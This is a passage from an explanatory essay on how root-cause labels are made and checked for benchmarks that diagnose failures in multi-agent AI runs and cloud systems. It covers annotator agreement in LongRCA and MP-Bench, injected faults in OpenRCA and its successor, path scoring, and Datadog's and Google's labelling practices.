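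In MP-Bench, all three experts flagged 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them flagged. If every run had exactly one unanimous step, there would be about six flagged steps per run, and each expert would have flagged about three, which is quite plausible for runs of this length. It is equally possible that the experts were unanimous about many steps in some runs and none in others. We would need the share of runs with at least one unanimous step to tell these possibilities apart.

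The instructions to the annotators add to the problem. The paper calls the flagged steps "failure-inducing", but the experts were asked to mark each action as correct or incorrect, and to mark every repetition of the same kind of failure. An incorrect action need not have caused the run to fail, since the agents may have corrected it later. And if WebSurfer scrolls the wrong way ten times, an expert who flags all ten and one who flags only the first will disagree about nine steps, even if they agree about what went wrong.

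The claim may still be true. The shop outage had four necessary factors, and the auditors of Who&When found runs with several candidate errors. But MP-Bench asked people to list mistakes, and their lists would differ in length even if the claim were false.

### LongRCA: 22 annotators and one step

LongRCA Bench did have its annotators label the root cause. Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang behind Who&When) collected 1,140 failed runs on five kinds of task, including software repair, web browsing and travel planning, which accounts for 60% of the runs. The runs average 156 steps, and half of them continue for at least 48 steps after the labelled step.

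The annotators were 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science, who typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on a run. They named the responsible role, such as the agent that books hotels, and the root step, which is the earliest step that introduced a decisive error nobody repaired by the end. Under the rules, if one agent gives a bad instruction and another carries it out, annotators label the instruction, and they don't blame a checking agent for missing someone else's error.

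In the main round, 294 runs had more than one annotator, which gives 310 pairs of labels to compare:

| | All pairs (310) | Pairs naming the same role (205) | Pairs naming different roles (105) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% | 59.0% | 3.8% |
| Within five steps | 50.3% | 67.3% | 17.1% |
| More than 20 steps apart | 38.1% | 24.4% | 64.8% |

Pairs of annotators named the same role 66.1% of the time. When they chose different steps, the steps were rarely close together, so giving credit for near misses wouldn't raise agreement much. Annotators who blamed different roles typically chose steps 42 apart, which suggests they had different accounts of what went wrong.

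Agreement had been even lower in a practice round on 100 other runs, where pairs of annotators chose the same step 24.7% of the time. The definition did not change between rounds, but the annotators refined how they searched long records and noted evidence. Practice may explain the improvement, though the second batch of runs may also have been easier.

One published case shows how fine the distinctions can be. A traveller wanted a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for at most $1,200. The accommodation agent recorded nightly prices as two-night totals in five entries, at steps 73 to 77. The team later chose the flat from step 74, listed at "$317 for 2 nights". The flat actually cost $634 for two nights, and with flights at $596 the trip came to $1,230 before food, which was over budget.

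The label is step 73, because that is the first entry with the mistake. An annotator who picked step 74, the entry for the flat the team chose, would count as disagreeing. A bigger difficulty is that the official evaluator failed this run for common-sense errors and never ran the budget test, so it isn't clear that correct prices would have made the run succeed.

### Two readings of 40.3%

What the 40.3% says about the annotators depends on whether there was a right answer to find. Suppose that every run has one true root step, that each annotator finds it with probability p, and that two annotators who miss it never pick the same wrong step. They agree only when both are right:

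p × p = 0.403, so p ≈ 0.63

A single annotator is then right about 63% of the time, which is a generous estimate. If two annotators sometimes choose the same wrong step, part of their agreement is shared error and each is right less often. Runs also differ in difficulty. If both annotators found the true step in 40% of the runs and chose different wrong steps in the rest, they would still agree 40% of the time, but each would be right in only 40% of the runs.

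If a failure has several defensible steps rather than one true step, 40.3% is the score one expert gets when graded against another expert's labels. A diagnostic agent that matches 40% of such labels is then doing as well as a human expert, and the other 60% of its answers aren't necessarily mistakes.

An agent can score above 40% even when annotators agree with each other only 40% of the time. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to argue against the common belief that human agreement limits a model's score, and its conclusion holds here whether or not a run has one true step. If it does, a perfect agent scores 63% against these annotators. If it doesn't, suppose 60% of experts would choose one step and the rest would spread evenly over four others. Two experts would agree 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 40% of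 the time, but an agent that always names the most popular step would score 60%.

On the first reading, the perfect agent's score understates its accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves more generally that accuracy against pooled human labels can give a lower bound on accuracy against the unseen truth. No such bound can hold for every agent, because an agent that had learned to reproduce the annotators' labels exactly would score 100% while being right only 63% of the time.

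### What adjudication adds

LongRCA's published labels don't exactly fit either reading, because experts kept working on them after the students finished. When two students disagreed, two experts read the run and both students' reasons, then settled on an answer. A final check of all 1,200 runs removed 60, some because their ambiguity could not be resolved.

If there is a true step, the final check should have improved the labels. At least one of two students would have found that step in 1 − 0.365² ≈ 87% of the runs, so experts who always recognised the right answer could raise the accuracy from 63% to 87%. But this applies only to runs with more than one annotator. Of the 1,041 runs with usable labels from the main round, 747 had just one, and the checker started from that annotator's answer. If the final check corrected none of those 747 labels, a perfect agent would score about 70% overall.

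If a failure has no true root-cause step, the experts could only label it according to their own preferences. Two people's preferences are probably more consistent than those of 22 people, so an agent could learn those two people's preferences and score well above 40% without understanding failures any better.

Giving the same disputes to a second pair of experts would test whether the labels are reproducible. Among the hospital reviewers, discussion within pairs hardly raised the agreement between different pairs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement figures don't estimate how accurate the final labels are or whether other experts would reproduce them.

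### How the diagnostic agents did

The best method on LongRCA is RCTA, which Zhang and colleagues designed themselves. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it finds the labelled step in 24.1% of the runs. RCTA collects suspicious steps from the whole record and then checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction. On a subset of 200 runs, it scored 31.5% with Kimi K3 and 27.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

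The 24.1% figure is not directly comparable with the students' 40.3%, because the first uses the adjudicated labels and the second uses the students' own. Zhang and colleagues also scored the methods against the students' labels. For each of the 294 runs with several annotators, they drew one student's label at random, and they repeated this process 10,000 times. RCTA matched 23.5% of the labels on average, so a second student still predicted the first student's answer much better than RCTA did. The students had an advantage, though, because they saw the official evaluator's verdict on each run, while the methods got only whatever feedback was already in the record.

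Swapping the labels left RCTA in first place in all 10,000 draws and kept the order of all six methods the same in 98% of them. Annotators can therefore disagree a lot without changing which method wins, at least when the winner is about six points ahead, but their disagreement might change the winner if the lead is only one or two points.

RCTA's answers are also not very consistent. When the researchers applied it three times to the same 30 runs, any two attempts gave the same step only 50% to 57% of the time.

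### Why other benchmarks report more agreement

Several similar benchmarks report much better agreement than LongRCA, and the reasons are mostly in how they measured it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, three developers labelled the 220 failed runs of TraceElephant. Their agreement before discussion was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, measured by *Krippendorff's alpha*. This is a relative of kappa that works with any number of annotators:

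alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Two people guessing among about 150 steps would almost never pick the same one, so LongRCA's raw agreement of 40.3% is roughly comparable to an alpha of 0.4. TraceElephant's runs are shorter, which makes the task easier. It is also unclear how many runs its alpha of 0.64 covers, because TraceElephant says that the annotators divided the runs evenly among themselves, but alpha requires at least two people to label the same run.

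TraceElephant's annotators could also see what each agent had been told before it acted, whereas Who&When's logs contain only what the agents produced. The researchers estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from those logs. In one case they re-ran the original system to recover the missing inputs, and most of the ambiguity disappeared. Some disagreement between annotators may therefore come from guessing at missing inputs rather than from different perspectives.

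High agreement within a benchmark doesn't mean that people outside it would accept its labels. When an agent makes up a fact and a checking agent fails to catch it, TraceElephant blames the checker, on the grounds that the run could still have been saved until then, while LongRCA blames the agent that made up the fact. Two teams of annotators, each following one of these rules perfectly, could disagree about both the agent and the step in every such case.

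Annotators may agree more often when they follow a rule for finding the critical step. In *CodeTracer* (2026), they start from the failed test and trace the errors backwards until they reach a step with no earlier error behind it. Two annotators labelled a random 15% of the runs and agreed on the critical step with a kappa of 0.73. They also had the reference solution and could try things out in the original environment, so the rule may not fully explain their agreement.

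Dropping difficult cases also raises reported agreement. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people label each run and kept the majority's answer. For its long software tasks, it excluded 24 of 110 runs because all three people had chosen different steps, and reported a kappa of 0.67 for the remaining 86. Counting the 24 as complete disagreement would lower kappa to about 0.53. A developer whose failed run resembles those 24 would learn little from the 0.67.

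### Three moments in one failure

Annotators may also disagree because "the step where it went wrong" can mean several things. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, split it into three markers and applied them to 1,184 failed runs of coding agents that work through a command line:

- The decisive error is the one that determined the eventual failure.
- Lock-in is the point after which the agent never got back on track.
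- The first observable sign is when something in the record first shows that the run has gone wrong.

The medians were around steps 7, 12 and 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. But measured within each run, the gap between the decisive error and lock-in had a median of only one step. A minority of runs stayed recoverable for much longer.

In one example, an agent had to build a website inside a project folder. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without any message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, it was committed to building the site in the wrong place. It kept writing pages without any error until step 23, when it tried to save its work and found that it was outside the project.

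LongRCA's rule would give step 2. TraceElephant's would give roughly step 6, if lock-in means the point when failure became inevitable. A person who starts from the visible symptom might well choose step 23. If a benchmark records all three, evaluators can distinguish a diagnostic agent that found the wrong step from one that answered a different question.

Lock-in is the hardest of the three to defend. Even at step 23, the agent could presumably have moved its pages into the right folder. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they call a run unrecoverable because they saw no recovery, not because they know none was possible.

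The reported weighted kappa is at least 0.94 for the three markers, by far the highest figure here. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, unlike exact agreement. More importantly, both annotators of a run started from the same draft, written by Claude Opus 4.6. If each keeps the draft's answer nine times out of ten, they will agree at least eight times out of ten, even if the draft is wrong. The 0.94 shows that the annotators seldom made very different changes to the draft, but not that they would have found the same step independently.

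### Telling ambiguity from error

When two annotators choose different steps, one of them may have missed something, or both choices may be reasonable. A method from language research can partly distinguish these cases. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave four annotators 500 pairs of sentences that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and asked whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The annotators could give more than one answer for each pair, and had to explain each answer in a sentence.

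At least a month later, the same four people reviewed all the answers and explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense. An answer counted as an error if the annotator who gave it rejected all of her own explanations for it, and as a legitimate reading if she accepted at least one.

In one pair, the first sentence said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second said that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator had labeled the second as following from the first. On second reading, that annotator rejected the label, as did everyone else, so it was a slip. Another had said that the two sentences contradict each other. She also changed her mind, but two of her colleagues found her original explanation reasonable.

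The annotators rejected about 11% of their own explanations. Removing those raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. The average number of different answers per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50 with the first filter and 1.28 with the second. Much of the apparent ambiguity was therefore error, but some remained after filtering.

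The same procedure would suit root-cause labels, because the annotators of both MP-Bench and LongRCA wrote down their reasons. An expert who blamed the careless check in the museum run may have missed that the search agent opened the wrong report, in which case she will probably withdraw her answer after reading a colleague's explanation. She will keep it if she saw both errors and thinks the check mattered more. The second round took Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators about 15 hours each, compared with 26 for the first.

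An even simpler check is to give people the same run again after a few weeks. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends measuring annotators' agreement with themselves, which language researchers rarely do, as well as with each other. If LongRCA's students repeated their own choice of step 90% of the time, their 40% agreement with each other would suggest stable differences in judgment. If they repeated it only 45% of the time, most of the disagreement would be noise. The lower figure wouldn't be surprising, since the analysts who mapped the Uber crash redrew only about a third of their own links after four weeks.

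More detailed labels can also show what a disagreement is about. In *Fine-MFA* (2026), two annotators mark a range of steps where the error began, cite the evidence, and describe how the error spread through the rest of the run. A disagreement is trivial if both annotators describe the same chain of events but one starts it at step 73 and the other at step 74. If they describe different chains, at least one of them may be wrong about what happened.

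None of these methods can catch a mistake that all the annotators find convincing. For example, four annotators may all blame hotel prices for the failure of the Fort Lauderdale trip, and give the same answer a month later, even though the evaluator failed the run for a different reason.

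## OpenRCA and its successor: labels from faults put in on purpose

Cloud engineers can get root-cause labels by causing failures themselves. They run a copy of a system, send it artificial traffic and break something at a known moment, for example by killing a program or delaying its network messages. Their record of what they broke, where and when becomes the label for this *injected fault*, so nobody has to infer the cause from the logs.

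Putting faults in on purpose avoids some of the problems with human labels. Hindsight can't bias the label, because the experimenters choose it before the failure happens. They also don't have to decide how far back to trace the causes, because they know the failure started with the fault they put in.

But the label records only what the experimenter changed, and the failure may have had other causes. Suppose she has a copy of the online shop, with its 240 connections at peak, silenced alert and broken failover script. She lowers the connection limit from 500 to 200, the shop goes down, and she records "database, connection limit". The load, the alert and the script were as necessary to this outage as the limit. They are missing from the label only because they were the same before and after she lowered the limit.

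### 335 failures and where their labels came from

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects 335 failures from a telecom database system, a bank and an online market. Each system has many components that call each other, so a fault in one can cause trouble in others. The failures come with 68 GB of metrics, logs and *traces*, each of which records the path of a single request through the components.

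Each question gives the diagnostic agent a half-hour window and asks for one or more of three things: the component where the failure began, the time and the reason. One question concerns the online market between 09:00 and 09:30 on 20 March 2022. Its label is "shippingservice-1" and "container read I/O load", meaning that one copy of the shipping service was reading too heavily from disk. The agent chooses from lists of possible components and reasons, and scores a point only if every requested item matches the label. A blind guess has about a 5% chance of matching the component, 11% for the reason and 3% for the time. The best model in the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.3% of the cases.

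Xu and colleagues took their data and labels from the AIOps Challenge, an annual competition in automating IT operations. They call the failures "real-world" and never say that anyone caused them deliberately, but other researchers treat them as injected faults. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the competition's 2021 dataset as a set of injected faults. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) notes that OpenRCA does not supply the injection time. The reasons on OpenRCA's list, such as "network packet loss", also resemble the settings of a fault-injection tool. The labels therefore probably record what the organisers broke, even if the systems were real.

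Xu and colleagues found missing data, inconsistent failure times and incorrect root-cause labels in those records. They started with 1,753 records and reduced the larger datasets, leaving 412. Three experienced engineers then checked the labels against the data and rejected 77 records, nearly one in five.

The engineers started from the label. If it gave the processor as the cause, they plotted the labelled component's processor readings and looked for something abnormal that began at the recorded time. They disagreed about only 8 of the 412 records, whereas LongRCA's students disagreed about the step in most of theirs. But the engineers had a much easier task, since they only had to confirm an answer they already had.

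They also didn't check the other components, so their review shows that the labelled component misbehaved at the right time, but not that it stood out from others that were misbehaving too. They removed every failure whose origin looked normal while components downstream of it showed problems, because people could only guess at the exact answer in those cases. Removing them makes the test fairer, but it also favours an agent that just looks for the strangest graph.

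An answer can also be scored as correct when its explanation is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, an agent was asked only which component had failed in the bank's system. It chose the server Tomcat01 and concluded that the server was losing network packets and might have memory leaks. The labelled reason was network latency, meaning that messages were slow, not lost. The answer counted as correct because it named the right component.

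### Can the data reveal the label?

Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* describes three of the bank labels that, according to the company, an agent cannot reliably recover from the data:

- **Case 0** blames high memory usage on a database server, but memory stood at about 98% before, during and after the fault.
- **Case 60** blames a full disk on the web server apache01. Thirteen components showed anomalies, many of them more than apache01 did.
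- **Case 47** blames heavy processor load on the component IG01, but its sibling IG02 behaved almost identically, and IG01 responded faster during the incident.

Traversal sells a diagnostic product, and its article argues that such benchmarks cannot measure what the product does best. The company therefore had an incentive to pick the worst examples, and three labels out of 136 don't show how common the problem is.

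The OpenRCA paper partly answers the complaint about Case 0. When the memory readings for a failure in the bank system showed nothing clear, the engineers relied on response times and logs instead, so a flat memory graph doesn't prove that the label can't be recovered from the data. But from slow responses, an agent could infer only that the server was in trouble, not that memory was the reason, because unlike the engineers, it doesn't know to look for a memory fault. Case 60 has the kind of label that would pass a review of one component at a time.

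Gopal and Krishnan examined the labels more systematically. They gave a language model the correct answer and had it look for a chain of evidence leading to it. They blamed the diagnostic agent's reasoning if the model found a chain the agent had missed, and called the data ambiguous if it found none. Two engineers agreed with the classifications. Gopal and Krishnan warn that a model with the answer can construct a chain that the evidence alone would not single out, so their method undercounts ambiguous cases. OpenRCA's engineers could have made the same mistake.

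Their other experiment shows that many of the labels can be recovered. The online market ran as two deployments, and Gopal and Krishnan turned their audits of one into rules about which signals go with which fault. When they gave these rules to an agent diagnosing the other deployment, it solved 28 of the 78 cases, up from 11 without them. Even rules written only from the names of the faults and the measurements raised the score to 15.

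The agent without the rules therefore lost points partly because it lacked information about how faults usually appear in this system, which an engineer who worked there would have. RCAFlow, another recent method, solves 34% to 47% of cases with its knowledge base, depending on the dataset, and 10% to 16% without it. A low score on OpenRCA may result as much from what the agent wasn't told about the system as from poor reasoning.

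### Most injected faults did nothing

An injected fault may be the wrong answer even if it was recorded correctly, because it may not have caused any failure. Fang and colleagues injected 9,152 faults into Train-Ticket, an open-source imitation of a railway booking site with 50 services. For each fault, they compared four minutes of normal operation with four minutes after the injection. They kept the case only if customers' requests failed significantly more often or became much slower. Only 1,430 injections, or 16%, met this standard.

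Nearly all the attempts to overload a processor or fill up memory failed. For these faults, the injection tool starts a separate program that competes with the service for resources. If the program requests too little, the service runs normally, and if it requests too much, the operating system shuts it down. Many other faults were in code that the simulated customers never used. By contrast, cutting off web requests midway caused visible trouble every time.

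In *When Failures Propagate* (2026), an AI agent that answers questions by searching documents also recovered from nearly all the faults injected into one set of tasks. That left 9 failed runs in one condition and 2 in another, too few for the main comparison.

These results fit Mackie's analysis. A broken function causes no failure until a customer does something that calls it, so the traffic is also a necessary part of the failure. The function is labeled as the root cause because it is the part the experimenters changed.

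Checking the effect on users is a sensible remedy, but it discards some subtle but genuine faults, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. It can also accept a harmless injection that happened to coincide with an unrelated problem. About 7,700 injections showed no effect. If the check raised a false alarm for 1% of harmless injections, roughly 77 of the 1,430 "validated" labels would be for faults that did nothing.

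Injection also doesn't guarantee a complete list of faults. Fang and colleagues left a dataset called GAIA out of one comparison because its logs showed many injected faults that nobody had labelled. An agent that correctly reported one of those faults would lose points.

### Counting alerts

Fang and colleagues also suspected that older datasets were too easy. To test this, they wrote a deliberately crude program called SimpleRCA. It raises an alert whenever a service's measurements, response times or error messages exceed a threshold, and then blames the service with the most alerts. They compared its results with the published results of more advanced methods:

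| Dataset | Advanced method | Its first choice was correct | SimpleRCA's first choice was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE2-TT | BARO | 67% | 80% |
| RE3-TT | BARO | 50% | 83% |
| RE3-SS | BARO | 0% | 83% |
| Nezha-TT | Nezha | 87% | 93% |
| Nezha-OB | Nezha | 93% | 91% |
| AIOps-2021 | ART | 72% | 63% |
| Eadro-TT | Eadro | 99% | 81% |

SimpleRCA won on 7 of the 11 datasets in the full comparison. Six of those wins were against BARO, which uses only metrics, so the result is a little less impressive than it sounds. BARO's score of 0% for its first choice is also odd, because the right service was among its first three choices 83% of the time. The format of its output may have kept the right answer out of first place. When we compare the first three choices, SimpleRCA still matches BARO or beats it by up to seven points on all six datasets.

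It succeeds because only the service with the injected fault showed strong symptoms in 68% of the cases in these datasets. No service showed strong symptoms in another 18%, and another service showed stronger symptoms in only 14%. An agent trained on such labels would learn to blame the service with the worst symptoms, but in a real outage the fault may have started in a different service.

On the 1,430 new cases, SimpleRCA's first choice was right only 28% of the time. The 11 advanced methods averaged 21%, and the best reached 37%. But SimpleRCA had the right service among its first five choices in 80% of the cases, compared with 67% for the best advanced method. An engineer with time to check five services would therefore still do best by counting alerts, although Fang and colleagues conclude that simple rules can't capture these failures.

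### Working forwards from the fault

OpenRCA's successor, *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is by many of the same researchers. It argues that labelling only the root cause reduces the task to "naive pattern matching". For each of its 500 failures, it also labels the *propagation path*, the chain of effects from the fault to the symptom users see.

Their labelling protocol, PAVE, traces the injected fault forwards from cause to effect. Suppose experimenters slow down the online shop's database. They can check whether the database's replies took longer than usual, then whether the services that call the database also slowed down, and so on until they reach the page that customers see. Each check is narrow, whereas somebody working backwards from the slow page would have to choose among dozens of odd-looking graphs without knowing which mattered.

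A program can do much of this work. According to its public page, *ops-lite*, an anonymous dataset of 500 failures that uses related software, is machine-labelled. Once a detector has confirmed that a fault had a visible effect, a program derives the path layer by layer from a specification of that kind of fault. *OpenRCA2 v1* (2026), a 500-case snapshot dated nearly two months before the OpenRCA 2.0 paper, also has program-generated paths.

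We can therefore be surer of the origin in such a label than of the path, because the experimenters chose the origin but the program inferred the path. Much like an investigation manual, the program's specification determines which links anyone can find. *OpenRCA2 v1* also dropped cases where the program found no path or found one containing a loop. Loops are common in real outages, for example when a slow service causes its callers to retry and the retries slow it down further.

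Fang and colleagues tested 11 language models on OpenRCA 2.0:

| What the agent had to get right | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Name at least one service at fault | 76.0% |
| Also connect that service to the symptom by a verified path | 61.5% |
| Name exactly the right set of causes | 20.7% |

In about a fifth of the cases where an agent named a correct service, it did not properly connect that service to the symptom. Fang and colleagues call this an "ungrounded diagnosis". *DataTrace* (2026), which tests agents on faults in data pipelines, calls a similar result a lucky guess.

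The much larger drop to 20.7% is a different problem. Some cases in *OpenRCA2 v1* have faults in two services, and if the same is true of the final benchmark, an agent can fail by finding only one of them. It can also fail by including a service that has no fault. An agent that lists five services to be safe will do well on the first measure and badly on the last, while an agent that names only one may do the opposite. Developers who use such labels have to decide which mistake would be worse for their engineers.

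### How to score a path

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, score the services and the links between them separately. They had nine kinds of diagnostic agent investigate 500 of the 1,430 Train-Ticket failures, and ran one of the nine with a second language model, which gave them 5,000 trajectories. They also reconstructed each failure's path from the injection records and the data, and checked it by hand. At the end of each run, the agent reported which services the fault had affected and how it had spread. Two formulas compare this account with the label:

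Node F1 = 2 × (services in both) / (services in the agent's account + services in the label)

Edge F1 = 2 × (links in both) / (links in the agent's account + links in the label)

In the slow shop, suppose the slowdown's true path is database → stock service → checkout → website. An agent names all four components but links the database directly to each of the other three. Its Node F1 is 2 × 4 / (4 + 4) = 1, a perfect score. Only one of its three links is right, so its Edge F1 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33. An engineer who trusted this account might try to protect the website from the database, when the website was waiting for checkout.

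Lu and colleagues found that agents had more trouble with the links than with the services, even when they correctly identified the source. The Uber crash analysts also agreed least about links. This is a reason for some caution about Lu and colleagues' labels, because people checked them. But Lu and colleagues knew where each fault began and which services could call each other, so they had much less to disagree about than the crash analysts did.

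Path labels can also fail a check against the data. For a later test, Lu and colleagues used RCA100, a set of 103 incidents from planned drills. They kept only the 57 in which the fault spread to at least one other service and the published data supported every link.

The paths help show why agents fail. In one run, the agent reached the faulty service at steps 37 to 40 but never looked at its metrics. It then went back to the service with the symptom and blamed that one. Scoring only the final answer would mark this diagnosis wrong without showing where the agent erred. Lu and colleagues grouped such failures into overlooked evidence, misread evidence and unsupported reasoning, and built a tool to guard against all three. The tool raised the share of correct diagnoses by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points on two other benchmarks, which suggests that the path labels had revealed real weaknesses.

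An agent's final account can still include a plausible link that the agent never checked. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead score what the agent looked at. They created 754 failures of 57 types in live systems, confirmed that each fault had taken effect, and saved a snapshot of the evidence. Every agent then investigates the same snapshot with the same tools. This avoids a problem with live tests, where the same injected fault can do more damage in one run than in another.

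Each case also has a map of the facts an investigation should establish, with alternative kinds of evidence for the same fact. In one failure, customers cannot pay because a database rejects new data. An agent starting from the payment service should find that this service depends on the order service, then look in the order service's logs for rejected writes.

GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis on incomplete evidence in 33.1% of the cases on one system and 29.4% on the other. None of the 11 models got more than 78% right on the first system or 68% on the second, so more than two in five of GPT-5's correct answers must have lacked some of the evidence. Not all of these answers were guesses. An agent may recognise a familiar fault from two clues and skip the remaining checks, as experienced engineers often do. But the agents had a list of the possible components and fault types, which made guessing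 easier than it would be in a real outage.

### What experimenters leave out

A label such as "container read I/O load" would only be the starting point of a real investigation. An engineer who found a service reading too heavily from disk would then ask whether the cause was a new release, a customer's huge order or a badly timed backup. When the fault was injected, the only further cause is the experimenter. Traversal has a commercial interest, but it correctly points out that OpenRCA's data contain no software releases or configuration changes, which often reveal the cause in practice.

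Cloud-OpsBench gets closer to real incidents by including configuration mistakes, such as a service whose settings send its traffic to programs that don't exist. But these mistakes are injected, so nobody made them under pressure, no reviewer missed them, and they didn't go unnoticed for months. In Leveson's three levels, injected faults cover the events and some of the conditions behind them, but nothing at the top level. An agent trained only on such labels would learn that failures begin with a recent technical change, and would have no reason to ask about a silenced alert.

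High scores on injected faults may therefore not carry over to real ones. *OOM-RL II* (2026) warns against assuming that causes are as certain in production data as in controlled benchmarks. *VERSE* (2026) gives a rough idea of the possible gap, though it uses failed runs of AI agents instead of outages. Its diagnostic tool found the exact step in 36.9% of 1,354 runs with an injected fault. In 22.6% of 208 ordinary failures, it chose a step that human annotators had flagged, compared with 9.7% for a random choice. The two sets of runs were different, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the labels, and some of it may come from annotator errors.

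Benchmarks built from real incidents, such as Datadog's, can include more of the missing conditions, but their labels again depend on human judgment. Experimenters could also make better use of their control over the test system. Unlike DoVer, which starts from a failed run, they could build the online shop with all four weaknesses and run it with every combination of them present or absent. After sixteen runs, they would know that each factor was necessary and could give an agent credit for any of the four. Because a test system has no staff, the runs would still not show why an engineer silenced the alert or why nobody tested the failover script.

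## Datadog and ReCast: labels collected at scale for testing and training

Companies that run large systems have plenty of real incidents to build tests from, but labelling them takes engineers' time. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, dealt with this by having its diagnostic agent help label the incidents. ReCast, a method for finding the decisive error in a failed AI run, used labels chosen by a vote among three language models.

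### What a Datadog label contains

Datadog's agent, Bits, investigates an alert by forming hypotheses and checking them against logs, metrics and other records. Shan and Ratchford's *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team* describes a benchmark of real incidents from hundreds of Datadog's own teams. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) The people who responded to each incident labelled it. An LLM judge scores the agent's conclusion on several criteria and passes or fails it.

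In April 2026, Barton explained in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* that each label has two parts. One is the root cause, for example that a program ran out of memory and the system killed it. The other is a "world snapshot" of the signals available at the time, which records, for example, where to find the memory readings, logs and recent releases. The agent can search the snapshot but never sees the root cause.

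The snapshot should exclude evidence that appeared only after the incident. But someone who already knows the cause chooses its contents, and Datadog's early snapshots contained little except the signals tied to that cause. Barton compares this to an open-book exam with only the relevant pages. Bits did better on these snapshots than in real investigations.

Datadog's snapshots now include clutter, such as components that belong to the same team or have a similar name. Datadog couldn't repair many of the old labels because the original records had expired, so it discarded them. The number of labels fell by 35% and the pass rate by roughly 11%. The new snapshots are more realistic, but Datadog chooses the clutter by working outwards from the known cause, so that cause is still near the middle of what the agent sees.

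Label writers also have to decide how far back to trace a cause. In one incident, programs kept crashing, and an early version of Bits reported that one had run out of memory. Shan and Ratchford call this "superficially correct", because a later version found that abnormally large messages had used up the memory. Their diagram shows a deeper cause, inefficient code for reading the messages. Whether the early answer passes depends on which of these causes the label writer chose. Barton reports that the root causes in newer labels are about 30% better, in the sense that they would hold up in a post-mortem where people keep asking "why?". Deeper labels also make the test harder, so an agent's scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

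### The agent helps write its own answer key

Datadog's engineers wrote the first labels by hand, which took too long. The company then began turning customers' feedback on Bits's investigations into labels, which produced them about ten times as fast. Bits now does much of the writing. It can turn a customer's "it was slow" into a statement about delays in a particular service, and it builds the causal chain from the alert to the root cause. Human reviewers correct the result instead of assembling it themselves. The time to validate a label fell by more than 95% in one week. Each label also gets confidence scores, and a person has to review it if they are too low.

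This feedback is risky because it starts from a diagnosis Bits has already made. If a customer approves a plausible but wrong diagnosis, the mistake can become the label, and Bits will be scored as correct for repeating it. A customer who knows the system and corrects Bits provides a much better label, and Barton says the team looks for negative feedback. He doesn't say what share of the labels comes from corrections.

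Barton mentions "several alignment studies" that compared Bits's root causes with human judgments, but gives no results. Neither Datadog article reports how often two responders working separately would give an incident the same label, though this is easy enough to measure. Engineers sorted 156 incidents by root cause for *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), then independently labelled 31 of them again, and agreement between the labels had a kappa of 0.89. They used only four broad categories, such as "infrastructure failures", so agreement on Datadog's much more specific causes would probably be lower.

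Label errors matter less for Datadog's main purpose, which is to detect when a new version of Bits is worse than the previous one. Early in development, the team gave Bits the name of the affected service at the start of each investigation. This helped in a handful of test cases but brought in irrelevant signals that made other investigations worse. A large set of labels would have revealed the problem even if some were wrong, because both versions would have been scored against the same labels. The comparison is less reliable when one version wrote or checked the labels, because the labels may favour that version's way of explaining failures.

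### Google scores the repair

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google tests its incident agents every night on recent incidents. Google grades its labels as bronze, silver or gold. Simple automatic rules produce the bronze labels, and human experts verify the gold ones. Programs also write the silver labels, but Google calibrates its confidence in these against the gold labels.

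Calibration is necessary because even a perfect agent loses points wherever a bronze label is wrong. Google has experts check a varied sample of incidents and uses their answers to estimate how often the agent is really right.

Many gold labels come from on-call engineers. When an engineer declares an incident under control, the system suggests a structured description of what she did, which she accepts, edits or rejects. This takes little time, but a tired engineer may accept a suggestion that is not quite right.

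These labels record how somebody stopped the damage, which is easier to establish than why it happened, so Google can reasonably require an exact match. An agent that suggests rolling back a release has to name the right program and version, while an LLM judge grades its reasoning separately. For the online shop, the label would be "undo the cache change". An agent that suggested raising the connection limit would score zero, even though that would also have ended the outage.

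A repair label also doesn't prove that the repair worked, since some incidents end on their own. After one of Google's agents acts on a live system, it waits to see whether the alert clears and investigates again if it doesn't. A cleared alert is better evidence than an engineer's click, although the timing could still be a coincidence. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often two experts would give the same gold label.

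### Hochstein's objection

A written incident report has no comparable check, as Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software incidents, argues in Surfing Complexity's *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026). Engineers can test code that a language model wrote, and during an outage they can see whether a model's diagnosis helps fix the problem. But a model that writes the report afterwards may invent a connection between two systems or miss a real one, and no failure will reveal the mistake.

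Hochstein is happy for language models to gather the material, but he objects to letting them write the report, because writing makes a person check whether the explanation fits the evidence. Someone who only reads a finished report is likely to accept it without checking, especially if they used the model to save effort. A model also won't talk to the people involved, so in the shop outage it couldn't learn why the engineer silenced the alert.

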